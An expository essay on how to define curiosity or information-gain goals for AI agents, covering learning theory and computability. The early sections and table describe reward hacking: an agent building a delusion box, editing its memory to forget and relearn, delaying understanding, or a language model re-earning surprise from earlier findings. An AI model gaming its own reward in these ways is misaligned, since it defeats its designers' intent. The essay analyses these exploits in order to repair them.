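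*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes a remedy for goals other than understanding, which is to define utility by what the agent's model implies about the world rather than by what the agent observes. An agent whose goal was a finished bridge would then gain nothing from a picture of one, provided its model was accurate enough to represent the delusion box.

### Forgetting and relearning

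The argument about the box assumes that the agent can't tamper with its own beliefs. Suppose it has established that hypothesis B is true. It then edits its memory to give B a probability of one in a thousand, and pulls the left lever until it is convinced again. Its new beliefs diverge from the edited ones by almost 10 bits, and it can repeat this as often as it likes.

If the designer measures information gain as a fall in entropy, the agent gains nothing overall, because the edit raised its entropy by as much as relearning lowers it. Another fix is to calculate what the agent should believe from its full history and original prior, ignoring its memory. The theoretical agents do this by definition, but a real machine would need a record of its history that it couldn't alter.

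An agent that seeks compression progress can raise its score without forgetting anything. Its reward is larger the later it notices a pattern, so it has a reason to delay understanding. The designer could remove this incentive by comparing the agent's old and new models on data fixed in advance, but then the agent would get no credit for understanding anything outside that data.

### Language models that seek surprise

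*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) used a form of information gain to direct scientific research. A language model proposes a hypothesis about a dataset, then writes and runs a program to test it. The system asks the model several times whether the hypothesis is true, before and after giving it the result. If eight of ten answers are "true" before the test and one of ten is afterwards, the system's estimate of the model's belief falls from 0.75 to 0.45. The test counts as a surprise because the estimate has crossed 0.5. The system then explores further in directions that have produced surprises, while still trying others.

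The researchers ran their method on 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, with 500 hypotheses for each. It found 5–29% more surprises than other search methods. People with graduate degrees in science and engineering were also surprised by 67% of these results. When the researchers instead rewarded hypotheses that the model rated as surprising, interesting or useful, people were surprised by 11%, 15% and 21% of the results, respectively. Changes in the model's beliefs were therefore a much better guide to human surprise than the model's ratings.

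However, the system asked the model for its prior belief about each hypothesis without reminding it of its earlier findings, so the system could earn the reward again for a consequence of an earlier discovery, much like the agent that forgets and relearns. In a follow-up, *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) showed the model its 25 most relevant earlier results before asking for its prior belief. The average number of surprises in a run of 200 hypotheses fell from about 85 to 53. Human experts discounted a smaller share of the surprises they reviewed, judging that earlier findings largely implied 13 of 44 in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

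Correcting the reward this way barely changed the number of genuine surprises the system found. It found about 31% more when the researchers also changed the search. The new search skipped duplicates and hypotheses that earlier results had already made likely or unlikely, and favored hypotheses unlike those already tested. A designer may therefore need to improve how an agent searches as well as what it maximizes. "Genuine" here still means surprising to a language model, though a better-informed one.

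Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that many other "curiosity" rewards for language models measure only how varied or unusual the model's own output is, not what it learns about the world. One of their examples is *CDE* (2025), which gives a model a bonus for responses to which it assigns a low probability. The bonus can help the model search for solutions, but the model can earn it without learning anything about its surroundings. Amayuelas and colleagues would reserve the word "curiosity" for systems that predict how the world will respond to their actions, improve those predictions as they go, keep what they learn and choose actions to learn more.

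Even a reward that depends on the world's response can go wrong if it measures any change in the model. *InfoPO* (2026) considers an assistant that earns reward when a user's reply changes what it is likely to do next. The assistant might learn to ask "Could you tell me more?" when it needs an order number, because long replies change its likely next step a lot. A model's beliefs can also change for the worse. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) notes that misleading documents can make a language model more uncertain.

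A designer who knows the answer can use a better reward. In the guessing game Twenty Questions, *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) rewards a model for the change in the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the right answer. The model can't raise its total reward by growing doubtful and then confident again, because the loss cancels the gain. But nobody can score an agent this way on questions that science hasn't answered.

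The following table matches each measure with a way to exploit it and a known repair.

| Measure | How an agent can raise its score | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise or prediction error | Watch noise | Reward learning progress or information gain |
| Accuracy about its own observations | Stay in a dark room or program a delusion box | Ask about the outside world |
| Accuracy on listed questions | Change the facts | Ask about laws, or about a time before the agent started |
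| Accuracy of beliefs it can choose | Trade one false belief for many true ones | Let Bayes' rule determine its beliefs |
| Information about the present state of the world | Throw dice or shuffle cards | Count only facts the agent can't create |
| Divergence from beliefs in memory | Forget and relearn | Use the full history and original prior |
| Compression progress | Put off looking for a pattern | Compare models on data fixed in advance |
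| A language model's surprise at test results | Test consequences of earlier findings | Remind it of those findings and change the search |
| A language model's confidence | Repeat one character | Check its answers against correct ones |
| Novelty of a language model's output | Write something unusual | Score its predictions about the world |

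## Which hypotheses can a learner settle in the limit?

Even an agent that can't cheat can answer a question only if its observations bear on the answer, and some questions stay open however long it watches. Since the 1960s, logicians, computer scientists and philosophers in a field called formal learning theory have worked out which questions these are. They look for methods that are sure to reach the right answer eventually, and mostly set aside how probable a hypothesis is and how long testing it would take.

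### A machine that may change its mind

Hilary Putnam's *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski* (1965) describes a machine that may change its answer to a yes-or-no question finitely many times before settling on the right one. Questions that such a machine can answer are called limit computable. "Does this program ever stop?" is one such question. No machine can answer it correctly for every program if its first answer must be final. But a machine can print "no", run the program, and print "yes" if the program stops, so it changes its answer at most once.

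Putnam proved that such a machine exists exactly when we can write both "the answer is yes" and "the answer is no" as "there is a number *a* such that every number *b* passes a test", where a computer can run the test for any given *a* and *b*. "The program stops" fits because it stops at some step *a*. "The program never stops" fits because it is still running at every step *b*. Nobody can write the truth of arithmetic sentences in general this way, which is why no program could approximate a near-optimal policy for the agent that had to judge them.

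Mark Gold published a paper on the same idea in the same journal issue. Putnam described these questions as decidable by "empirical" means, because someone who always trusts the machine's latest answer will make only finitely many mistakes. Other philosophers, notably Kevin Kelly, later applied the idea to science, where the input is an endless series of observations.

### Questions about an endless stream

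Suppose an agent watches a lamp forever and writes 0 for each green flash and 1 for each red one. A hypothesis is true of some endless streams of 0s and 1s and false of the others. A learner is any rule that gives an answer after every finite beginning of a stream. Kelly's classification sorts hypotheses by how well any learner could possibly do on them.

1. *Verifiable with certainty.* If the hypothesis is true, a finite number of observations will eventually prove it.
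2. *Refutable with certainty.* If the hypothesis is false, a finite number of observations will eventually disprove it.
3. *Verifiable in the limit.* Some learner settles on "true" if the hypothesis is true, and never settles on "true" if it is false.
4. *Refutable in the limit.* Some learner settles on "false" if the hypothesis is false, and never settles on "false" if it is true.
5. *Decidable in the limit.* Some learner settles on the right answer in either case.

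"A 1 will appear" is verifiable with certainty, because a single 1 proves it. It is not refutable with certainty, because a 1 may still follow any number of 0s. Its negation, "No 1 ever appears", is therefore refutable but not verifiable. A learner can decide both in the limit by assuming that no 1 will ever appear and changing its answer if one does. The learner has to risk being wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) compares an ornithologist who supposes that all ravens are black until a white one appears with a skeptic who never goes beyond the evidence. If all ravens are black, the skeptic never answers the question.

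The hypothesis "exactly two 1s appear" is neither verifiable nor refutable with certainty, because another 1 could always appear later, but it is decidable in the limit. The learner answers "false" at first, "true" after the second 1 and "false" again after the third, so it changes its answer at most twice.

"Only finitely many 1s appear" is harder, because it is consistent with every finite record. A learner can verify it in the limit by answering "true" after every 0 and "false" after every 1. If the 1s run out, the learner says "true" from then on. Otherwise it keeps going back to "false". But no learner can refute the hypothesis in the limit. Suppose one could, and an adversary chooses the stream. The adversary shows 0s until the learner answers something other than "false", which must happen because the hypothesis would be true if the 0s continued forever. The adversary then shows a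 single 1 and returns to 0s until the learner again answers something other than "false". Repeating this forever produces infinitely many 1s, so the hypothesis is false, yet the learner never settles on "false".

"The long-run frequency of 1s is one half" means that the share of 1s so far comes as close to one half as anyone likes and stays that close. No learner can verify this in the limit, or refute it. Against a learner that tries to verify it, the adversary steers the share toward 3/4 until the share is close to 3/4 and the learner has answered something other than "true". It then does the same with 5/8, 9/16 and so on. The share converges to one half, so the hypothesis is true, but the learner never settles on "true". Against a learner that tries to refute it, the adversary alternates 0s and 1s until the learner answers something other than "false", then shows 1s until they make up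 at least three quarters of the stream so far, and repeats. The share doesn't converge to one half, so the hypothesis is false, but the learner never settles on "false".

| Hypothesis | With certainty | In the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A 1 will appear | Verifiable | Decidable |
| No 1 ever appears | Refutable | Decidable |
| Exactly two 1s appear | Neither | Decidable |
| Only finitely many 1s appear | Neither | Verifiable |
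| Infinitely many 1s appear | Neither | Refutable |
| The long-run frequency of 1s is one half | Neither | Neither |

### Open and closed sets

Mathematicians had already studied these classes in topology. A set of streams is open if every stream in it has a finite beginning that guarantees membership, however the stream continues. The hypotheses that are verifiable with certainty are therefore exactly the open sets, and the refutable ones are the closed sets, whose complements are open.

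If we join verifiable hypotheses with "or", even infinitely many, the result is verifiable, because proving one of them proves the whole. If we join them with "and", the result is guaranteed to be verifiable only when there are finitely many. For example, "a 1 appears after step *n*" is verifiable for every number *n*, but all of these hypotheses together mean that infinitely many 1s appear, which no finite record can prove.

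The next level up consists of refutable hypotheses joined with "or", one for each whole number. For example, "at most *n* 1s appear" is refutable for every *n*, and joining all of these gives "only finitely many 1s appear". Hypotheses of this form are exactly those verifiable in the limit. To verify one, a learner lists its parts and tracks the first part that the evidence hasn't refuted. It answers "false" whenever that part changes and "true" otherwise. The changes eventually stop if some part is true, and continue forever if none is. Conversely, if a learner can verify a hypothesis in the limit, the hypothesis is equivalent to "for some *n*, this learner answers 'true' at every step from *n* on", and each value of *n* gives a refutable part.

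The negations of these hypotheses are refutable in the limit. A hypothesis is decidable in the limit if both it and its negation have the required form. Further levels alternate "and" with "or" in the same way. The frequency hypothesis, which is on the third level, is that for every margin there is a step after which the share of 1s stays within that margin of one half.

Scientists usually choose among several rival hypotheses rather than between one hypothesis and its negation. According to a theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a learner can be guaranteed to settle on the right rival if and only if each rival consists of refutable claims joined with "or".

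### A classification that survives translation

This classification depends only on which observations rule out which hypotheses, so translating a hypothesis into other words doesn't change how it is classified. Earlier attempts to measure simplicity or closeness to the truth gave results that depended on the choice of vocabulary.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the best-known test case. Call an emerald "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined before that date fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", so it is hard to say why we should prefer the first rule. Suppose that either all emeralds are green or all are grue for some unknown date. A learner that guesses "green" until it sees a blue emerald will settle on the right answer and change its mind at most once. A learner that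 always predicts a switch to blue at the next emerald will never reach the right answer if all emeralds are green. People who grew up with the word "grue" would have to agree, although they would describe the two rules differently.

Learning theorists have used such cases to define simplicity only in terms of what evidence can rule out. They show that if a learner changes its mind as few times as possible in the worst case, any hypothesis it adopts must be the simplest one that fits the evidence. Oliver Schulte applied this approach to particle physics. His method selects the set of conservation laws that allows every reaction physicists have observed and forbids as many others as possible. On the known data, its predictions agree exactly with those of the conservation laws in the Standard Model, such as the conservation of electric charge. With about 200 known particles, the method would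 change its selection at most about 200 times.

This measure of understanding still depends on the designer's choices, because the designer has to say which streams are possible. In some versions of Goodman's puzzle, which allow a different set of streams, the learner that changes its mind least predicts that emeralds are grue.

### What the learner may assume

Assumptions can also turn an unanswerable question into an answerable one. No learner can decide in the limit whether only finitely many 1s appear. But if the learner may assume that either the 1s or the 0s eventually run out, it can always guess that the symbol it saw last will continue, and after some point every guess will be right. The learner sees the same evidence as before, but the assumption rules out streams in which both symbols keep returning.

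The frequency question also becomes easier if the 0s and 1s come from independent tosses of one coin. The learner can say "fair" whenever the share of heads is within 1/*n*^(1/4) of one half, where *n* is the number of tosses. After a million tosses, this margin is about 0.03, while chance typically moves the share by only about 0.0005. The probability of a correct answer approaches 1 whether or not the coin is fair, since the margin eventually becomes smaller than any bias. Genin and Kelly's *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* shows that open sets play the same role here as before. A learner can verify that the coin is biased, with an arbitrarily small risk of error, but can only refute that it is fair.

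A still stronger assumption is that a deterministic program generates the stream. Programs can be numbered, so an ideal learner could list all the streams they generate and always guess the first that fits its observations. Only finitely many wrong streams come before the true one, and the learner rejects each one when it first conflicts with the data. The learner therefore settles on the true stream and can correctly answer every question about it, including the frequency question.

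An agent with a prior makes a softer assumption. A theorem of the mathematician Paul Lévy implies that an agent that follows Bayes' rule is certain in advance that its probability for any hypothesis in the table will converge to 1 if the hypothesis is true and to 0 if it is false. This is consistent with the adversary arguments because the agent gives a probability of zero to the set of streams on which it fails.

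Suppose an agent gives half its probability to fair coin tosses that continue forever and half to tosses that stop at some step and leave only 0s, with a weight proportional to 1/*n*² for stopping at step *n*. It then sees 1s at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with 0s everywhere else. After the 1 at step 1,024, about 20 more 0s are enough to convince it that the 1s have probably stopped. It stays convinced until step 2,048, when the cycle repeats. The stream contains infinitely many 1s, but the agent spends nearly all its time believing they have probably stopped. An agent with a universal prior would eventually learn the pattern, because a short program generates this stream. A universal prior excludes far fewer possibilities, but it still excludes some.

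### When the learner is a computer

The ideal learner needs a list of all the streams that programs generate, but no program can produce this list. If one could, another program could use it to generate a new stream by flipping the first symbol of the first stream, the second symbol of the second stream and so on. This stream would differ from every stream on the list, so the list would be incomplete. As with the universal prior, the list cannot be computed because no program can filter out the programs that stop producing symbols.

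Gold proved in 1967 that no computable learner can identify every stream that a program generates. Identifying a stream means settling on one program that produces it.

1. *Find a change of mind.* Take any learner and any finite record. If it kept its current guess whether 0s followed forever or 1s followed forever, it would have the same final guess for two different streams, and one of these would be wrong. So some number of further 0s, or some number of further 1s, must make it change its guess.
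2. *Repeat.* A program can run the learner on both continuations until it finds such a change. It then adds those symbols to the record and searches again.
3. *Compare.* The program generates an endless stream on which the learner changes its mind infinitely often. The learner was supposed to identify every such stream, so it fails.

A similar construction works against predictors. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) points out that for any program that predicts the next bit after every history, there is a computable stream whose next bit is always the opposite of the prediction. The paper distinguishes this from Gold's theorem, since a learner that fails to settle on one program can still predict fairly well.

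A computer can carry out the ideal learner's method on any class of streams if a single program can list the streams and compute every symbol of each one. The learner guesses the first stream on the list that fits the symbols seen so far. Gold's example was the primitive recursive functions, roughly those a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is set before they start. These include nearly everything people compute in practice, but the designer has to rule out all other streams in advance.

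A designer can instead give the learner more to observe. In *Learning Algorithms in the Limit*, Papazov and Flammarion (2025) consider a learner that sees a function's inputs and outputs and a rough upper limit on how many steps each computation took. A robot with a clock could get such a limit by timing a terminal. The learner can then discard a candidate program that takes too long, without waiting to see whether it ever finishes. Because the limit is rough, the learner must also try different scales for it. Papazov and Flammarion prove that such a learner can learn every function that a program can compute, including functions that give no answer for some inputs. They also show that inputs and outputs are enough if the learner can assume a limit on computing time, for example that the time grows no faster than some power of the input's length.

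Both methods work through the possible programs from the smallest up, which is too slow to be practical. A simple kind of computer with ten internal states and two symbols already has about 10³⁵ possible programs. Papazov and Flammarion also study a learner that watches the computation itself. This gives the learner much more information, but they prove that even for functions that are fast to compute, the amount of data needed can outgrow any polynomial in the size of the program.

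### Learning from examples alone

Gold's most famous theorem concerns a different shortage of evidence. To model how children learn a language from the sentences they hear, Gold defined a language as a set of sentences. The learner hears only sentences from an unknown language, in any order, and eventually hears each one at least once. Nobody tells the learner which sentences are not in the language. The learner identifies the language if it settles on a correct guess.

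Suppose the possible languages are all the finite ones and one infinite one. No learner can identify every language in this class, however much computing power it has.

1. *Start with one sentence.* The adversary repeats *s*₁. If it did so forever, the language would be the one that contains only *s*₁, so the learner must eventually guess that.
2. *Add another.* The adversary now repeats *s*₁ and *s*₂ until the learner guesses the language that contains just those two. It then adds *s*₃, and so on.
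3. *Look at the whole stream.* Every sentence of the infinite language comes up, and no others do. The infinite language is therefore the right answer, but the learner has guessed one finite language after another and never settles.

Each half of the class is easy to learn on its own. A learner can identify every finite language by guessing that the language contains just the sentences heard so far, and it can identify the infinite language, if that is the only possibility, without hearing anything. The theorem depends on how the possible languages overlap, not on how complicated any of them is. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) shows that many writers have misunderstood this and blamed the learner's failure on the complexity of human grammar. Johnson also doubts that the theorem reveals much about children, because its standard for learning requires success on every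 possible sequence of sentences, including sequences no child would ever hear.

In 1980 Dana Angluin showed that, roughly, a learner can identify the languages in a class if and only if each of them has a finite "telltale" set of sentences such that no smaller language in the class contains the whole set. Once the learner has heard a language's telltale sentences, it can guess that language without risking that the true one is smaller. The infinite language in Gold's theorem has no telltale, because any finite set of its sentences is itself a language in the class.

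Better evidence solves the problem here too. If the learner hears every possible sentence, labeled as belonging to the language or not, it can guess the infinite language until a label contradicts that guess, and from then on guess the set of sentences with positive labels. An agent can get such labels by testing sentences for itself, but not by only reading a library. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) reports two more recent remedies. One lets the learner give a short list of candidates, and the other shows the learner how a machine that recognizes the language processes each sentence.

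### Producing examples without knowing the rule

Language models produce endless new sentences, although it isn't clear that they have identified any grammar. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) therefore changed the task in *Language Generation in the Limit*. The learner still sees only examples, but it has to produce sentences of the language that haven't appeared yet, rather than name the language. It succeeds if it makes only finitely many mistakes.

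One of their examples uses numbers in place of sentences. The unknown language is a set of evenly spaced whole numbers that continues upward forever and either has a lowest number or continues downward forever too. An adversary can stop any learner from identifying the set by showing it lower numbers whenever it seems to have found where the set starts. But a learner that has seen 3 and 10 can safely produce 17, 24, 31 and so on, because every such set that contains 3 and 10 also contains those numbers.

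Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that generation is possible for every countable class of infinite languages, including classes that no learner can identify.

1. *Keep the safe candidates.* At each step, the learner considers a longer part of the list and discards languages that don't contain all the examples. It calls a remaining language critical if every remaining language earlier in the list contains it.
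2. *Wait for the true language.* An earlier language that doesn't contain the whole true language will eventually be missing one of the examples, and the learner will discard it. From some step on, the true language is therefore always critical.
3. *Use the last critical language.* Critical languages are nested, each inside the ones before it. The last one the learner has reached is then either the true language or part of it, so any new sentence from it is correct.

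The learner can't tell which critical language is the true one, but it doesn't have to. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) compares this to how a model can keep writing valid Python programs without recovering Python's complete grammar.

Some assumption about the possible languages is still necessary. If any infinite set of sentences might be the language, the adversary can leave out every sentence the learner produces. *Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) identifies exactly which classes allow generation when a list isn't available. *GenLimitLib* (2026), a library of computer-checked results in this field, covers a version in which the adversary can also spoil the evidence by mixing the learner's earlier outputs into the examples. In this version, if the learner must choose its proposals from a fixed family of languages and can't use randomness, the adversary can defeat it with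 only three possible languages.

Generation is an attractive goal for a designer because an agent can achieve it in so many cases, but it requires less than understanding does. If the unknown set contains every whole number, an agent that counts up from 3 in sevens never makes a mistake, yet it misses six sevenths of the numbers above 3. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) notes that the original definition allows only finitely many errors but doesn't require the learner to cover much of the language. Requiring full coverage brings back the old difficulty. *Generation from Noisy Examples* (2025) reports a proof that learners can't in general achieve both breadth and consistency. Researchers have since defined intermediate goals, such as producing a certain fraction of the language, and *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) continues that work.

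A valid example also isn't necessarily worth having. *Flood and Harvest* (2026) considers a generator of mathematical statements that sees examples of valuable ones. The generator must never produce an invalid statement, and it should cover as many valuable ones as possible. The paper proves that generating valuable mathematics in this setting also requires generating trivia. An agent rewarded for every valid statement would have no reason to sort the valuable statements from the trivia, just as an agent rewarded for every truth had no reason to stop at "p or q".

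### Credit for questions no learner can settle

Suppose the designer offers one point for choosing the right one of two rival theories of the tides under a heavier moon, and nothing the agent could observe would tell them apart. If the agent gives one theory a probability of 0.6, it expects 0.6 points for choosing it, whether it does a century of research or none. The offer adds the same amount to the value of every policy that ends in that choice, so it gives the agent no reason to do the research. A goal made up entirely of such questions would still give every policy an expected value, but all policies that end in the same guesses would be equally good.

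"Only finitely many 1s appear" is less hopeless, since observations do bear on it. But no finite history shows whether the agent's answer is right, so the designer can never score it. The designer could instead define the score over the whole endless history. A learner would then have some chance of earning it, but the estimate of that chance would depend on the prior, and every learner would fail on some streams. If the designer rewarded the agent for its own confidence, the agent that saw 1s at steps 1, 2, 4 and 8 would get a nearly perfect score while being wrong almost all the time.

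The designer could give credit only for questions that some learner can settle. In science, whether a question can be settled depends on what researchers can observe and what they assume. For example, some psychologists try to infer the parts of the mind from the abilities that patients lose after brain damage. Clark Glymour argued that no amount of evidence about what people can and can't do would distinguish between some possible arrangements of these parts. Jeffrey Bub replied that a complete set of such observations would reveal the arrangement, given certain restrictive assumptions about how the parts connect. Glymour also looked for richer evidence, such as pairs of patients in which one understands speech but not writing and the other the reverse.

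An agent that makes stronger assumptions can settle more questions, but it may settle on the wrong answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a learner that assumes either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. It starts with either guess and switches only when more than 70% of the swans it has seen are the other color. If one of the two hypotheses is true, the learner will eventually settle on it. If white and black swans alternate forever, both hypotheses are false, but neither color exceeds 70% after the first swan, so the learner settles permanently on one of them anyway.

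## Can a computer pursue the goal, and do uncomputable truths count?

Even if the designer includes only questions that some learner can settle, the learner still has to be a computer. The universal prior covers infinitely many programs, some of which never finish running, so no computer can calculate with it exactly. Whether a computer can still seek information depends on how far the calculation is from computable, which logicians measure on a scale.

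### From the halting problem to a hierarchy

The scale begins with the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. Suppose a program H answered this correctly for every program. We could then write a second program that runs H on the second program's own text and does the opposite, running forever if H outputs "stops" and stopping if H outputs "never stops". H is wrong about this program, so H can't exist.

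A halting oracle is an imaginary device that immediately answers every such question. A computer connected to one could solve exactly the limit computable problems. To find where a series of answers settles, it would use the oracle to check whether the series ever changes after step 1, after step 2 and so on, until the oracle answered no.

That computer could not solve the halting problem for programs that use the oracle, because the same trick works on them. A stronger oracle could solve that problem, but programs using it would have their own halting problem, and so on without end. Logicians call this series of levels the arithmetical hierarchy. Level 1 contains what an ordinary computer can solve, level 2 what it can solve with a halting oracle, and level 3 what it can solve with the stronger oracle. Whether a program stops on every possible input is a level 3 problem, since a computer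 with only a halting oracle could check the inputs one by one but might never finish. The general problem of deciding which arithmetic sentences are true lies above every level.

Leike and Hutter require an ideal agent to be limit computable because level 2 is the highest level that an ordinary computer can approach.

### Approximating the universal prior

They first consider an agent that only watches a lamp. The universal prior gives a probability to every sequence of flashes, and a computer can approximate that probability from below. The computer runs all programs in parallel, and whenever a program of *n* bits has printed something that begins with the sequence, the computer adds 2⁻ⁿ to its estimate. The estimate never falls and converges on the right value. But, as with Kolmogorov complexity, the computer generally can't calculate how close its estimate is.

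Leike and Hutter prove that no computer can calculate these probabilities outright, again by considering a lamp that does the opposite of what is predicted. If a computer could calculate them, a program could use them to make the lamp always flash the less likely color. Each flash would at least halve the probability of the sequence, so after *t* flashes it would be at most 2⁻ᵗ. But if the program is, say, 1,000 bits long, the prior gives any sequence it prints a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. After 1,001 flashes, the probability would have to be both at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰¹ and at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is impossible.

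To predict the next flash, the agent needs the conditional probability of green, which is the probability of its history followed by green divided by the probability of its history. Suppose that after a day the computer has found programs with a total weight of 0.004 that print the history, and those that continue with green make up 0.003 of that weight. Its estimate is 0.75. If it then finds a program of weight 0.001 that prints the history and continues with red, the estimate falls to 0.6. Finding more programs that continue with green could raise it again. Both totals converge, so their ratio does too. The prediction is therefore limit computable, although Leike and Hutter show that a computer can't approximate it from below.

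Because some programs stop printing, the probabilities of green and red add up to less than 1. Rescaling them at each step keeps the predictions at level 2 and makes them no less accurate. Removing every program that eventually stops printing would instead put the predictions out of an ordinary computer's reach, at least in some programming languages. For example, a program can test another program on one input after another and print a symbol each time the other program halts. It prints forever only if the other program halts on every input, and deciding whether that happens is the level 3 problem described above.

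### When two levers are almost equally good

For an agent with a finite lifetime, expected information gain combines such predictions using addition, multiplication, division and logarithms. These operations preserve limit computability, so a computer can approximate the value of every action, but choosing the best action is harder.

Suppose both levers are worth exactly 0.3 bits. The computer's estimates might be 0.301 and 0.299 after an hour, then 0.2999 and 0.3001 after a day, and their order might keep changing forever. A program that always picks the lever with the higher estimate would then never settle on one. Leike (2016) points out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that it is difficult to determine whether actions are tied, although choosing between tied actions is easy. Even a computer with a halting oracle could only compare the two values to more and more decimal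 places.

An agent that tolerates a small loss avoids this. Suppose it tolerates a loss of 0.01 bits on this pull. The program can then keep its current choice until the other lever's estimate is more than 0.005 bits higher. Once both estimates are accurate to within 0.001 bits, a switch means the new lever is better by at least 0.003 bits, so the program can switch at most once more. The lever it settles on is at most 0.007 bits worse than the other.

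Leike and Hutter (2017) compare several agents in this way in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*. The table gives an upper bound that they prove on each agent's level.

| Agent | Near-optimal policy | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks reward in a known, computable world | Level 1 | Level 2 |
| AIXI, which seeks reward in an unknown world | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| Entropy-seeking, with a finite lifetime | Level 2 | Level 3 |
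| Information-seeking, with a finite lifetime | Level 2 | Level 3 |

By these bounds, seeking information about an unknown world is no harder than seeking reward in one. But the bounds might not be the lowest possible. In 2015 Leike and Hutter asked whether the best knowledge-seeking policies need level 3, and expected that they do. Their 2017 paper still gives only upper bounds for these policies.

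They also asked whether BayesExp is limit computable. BayesExp is Tor Lattimore's agent that seeks reward but switches to seeking information whenever it could gain more than a certain amount of it. They expected that it isn't limit computable, but in 2017 they still didn't know. They built a limit-computable version from near-optimal policies, and its average shortfall in reward tends to zero in every computable world if it discounts the future suitably. The 2017 paper still lists a third question as open, whether removing silent programs has the same effect in every programming language. More recently, Wyeth and Hutter showed that a computer can approximate some expected utilities from below, but they note that this doesn't directly improve the known approximation of AIXI.

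The finite lifetime matters to these results. If the agent instead lives forever and discounts later information, Leike and Hutter can place near-optimal policies only at level 3 without further assumptions. Assuming a limit on the information each step can provide should bring them back to level 2. For a two-color lamp and a discount of 1% per step, all information more than 2,000 steps ahead is worth less than a millionth of a bit, so the agent can plan 2,000 steps ahead at each step and ignore the rest.

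Limit computability is a weak guarantee for a machine that has to act. An agent that must pull a lever every minute has to use whatever answer its program has reached by then, and these theorems don't limit how bad that answer may be. The goal meets the third condition only in the sense that the program would find a near-optimal action given unlimited time before each pull.

### A box that no computer could replace

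The universal prior includes only worlds that a computer can at least approximate, and the real world might not be one of them. Suppose the agent finds a box in the lever room. When the agent types in a program, the box flashes green to indicate that the program will stop, or red to indicate that it won't. Could the agent ever have reason to believe the box is a halting oracle?

Popper held that a scientific hypothesis must be refutable, but computation can expose only one of the two kinds of mistake that would refute "this box is a halting oracle." If the box flashes red for a program that stops, the agent can expose the mistake by running the program. But if it flashes green for a program that never stops, the program keeps running and never gives the agent proof of a mistake.

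A better box would give, with each green flash, a number of steps within which the program will stop. The agent could then run the program for that many steps to check whether it does. The agent could expose any mistake, so the hypothesis that the box makes none could be refuted with certainty if it were false, even though no computer could do what the box does.

This works at higher levels too. Suppose the box indicates whether a program stops on every input. If it answers no, it must also give an input on which the program runs forever, and the agent can test that input. If it answers yes, the agent may choose any input, and the box must give a number of steps within which the program stops on it. Every wrong answer has a test that would expose it.

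A real agent receives only finitely many bits at each step, so the box has to display a large number one digit at a time. A faulty box might never stop, and the agent would wait forever for the end of the number without ever seeing an error. Setting a maximum length wouldn't solve this, because the longest running times of short programs outgrow every limit a computer can calculate. A perfect box would sometimes have to exceed the maximum.

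Another box, however, needs only one flash per answer. The agent types in a program that prints either 0 or 1 if it stops. The box must flash red if the program prints 0 and green if it prints 1, but may flash either color if the program never stops. The agent can expose any mistake by running the program until it prints something. No computer could replace this box. If one could, we could write a program that runs the replacement on the program's own text, then prints 1 if the result is red and 0 if it is green. This program would always stop, and the replacement would give the wrong color for it.

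So an agent that sees only one bit at a time can still test a hypothesis that goes beyond anything a computer could do. But this box is weaker than a halting oracle, and it is the most powerful device that the agent can test in this way. A computer connected to the box could go through all the statements of arithmetic in order. For each one, it would type in a program that searches for a proof or a disproof from the usual axioms and the answers already given, and prints 1 if it finds a proof or 0 if it finds a disproof. If the axioms are consistent, the full set of answers never contradicts them. The computer could use these answers to imitate a halting oracle, or any stronger device that the language of arithmetic can describe. Some of its answers might be false, but nobody could prove that from those axioms alone.

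The agent might still prefer the hypothesis that the box is a halting oracle, because it is simpler than the hypothesis that the box imitates one. Under a simplicity prior, this difference in simplicity would shift the odds by a fixed factor, which further observations might never increase.

### Complete and partial hypotheses

The hypothesis about the one-flash box is partial, because it doesn't specify what the box does when a program never stops. Each hypothesis in a universal prior is complete, meaning it gives a probability to every observation after every history. A computer can test a complete hypothesis, even in the limit, only if the hypothesis describes a computable world.

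The proof is short for a hypothesis that predicts one particular endless stream of flashes. Suppose a program reads the flashes and settles on "true" for that stream and no other. From some step on, say step 1,000, it always answers "true" on that stream. On any other stream with the same first 1,000 flashes, it must later give some answer other than "true". A second program can use this to predict the next flash by trying both colors, with all their possible continuations, in parallel. Every continuation of the wrong color eventually leads to an answer other than "true". Because there are only two colors at each step, the second program finds this out in finitely many steps and rules out the wrong color. By repeating this, it generates the whole stream.

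A halting oracle's answers to a numbered list of all programs form a stream that no computer can generate. So no computer can settle on "true" for that stream and no other. But the hypothesis that the one-flash box makes no mistakes allows many streams. No computer can generate any of them, though a computer can refute the hypothesis with certainty if it is false.

An agent with a universal prior has no such hypothesis. Any finite set of the box's answers fits some program, so the agent could keep replacing one program with a longer one without ever concluding that the box does something uncomputable. A designer who wants the agent to discover such a box would have to give it partial hypotheses as well, and define how much it learns when one survives a test.

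The information gain from a halting oracle is also surprisingly small. Suppose the oracle reports whether each of 1,000 programs ever stops, and 412 of them do. A short program that contains the number 412 can work out all 1,000 answers by running the programs in parallel until 412 have stopped, since the rest never will. Any number up to 1,000 takes about 10 bits to write, so an agent with a universal prior can gain only a little over 10 bits from all the answers together, plus the fixed length of the rest of the short program. Yet the answers might settle a question such as whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, because a program can search for an exception and stop if it finds one. A machine with limited computing power could learn a great deal from such answers, even though their information gain by this measure is small.

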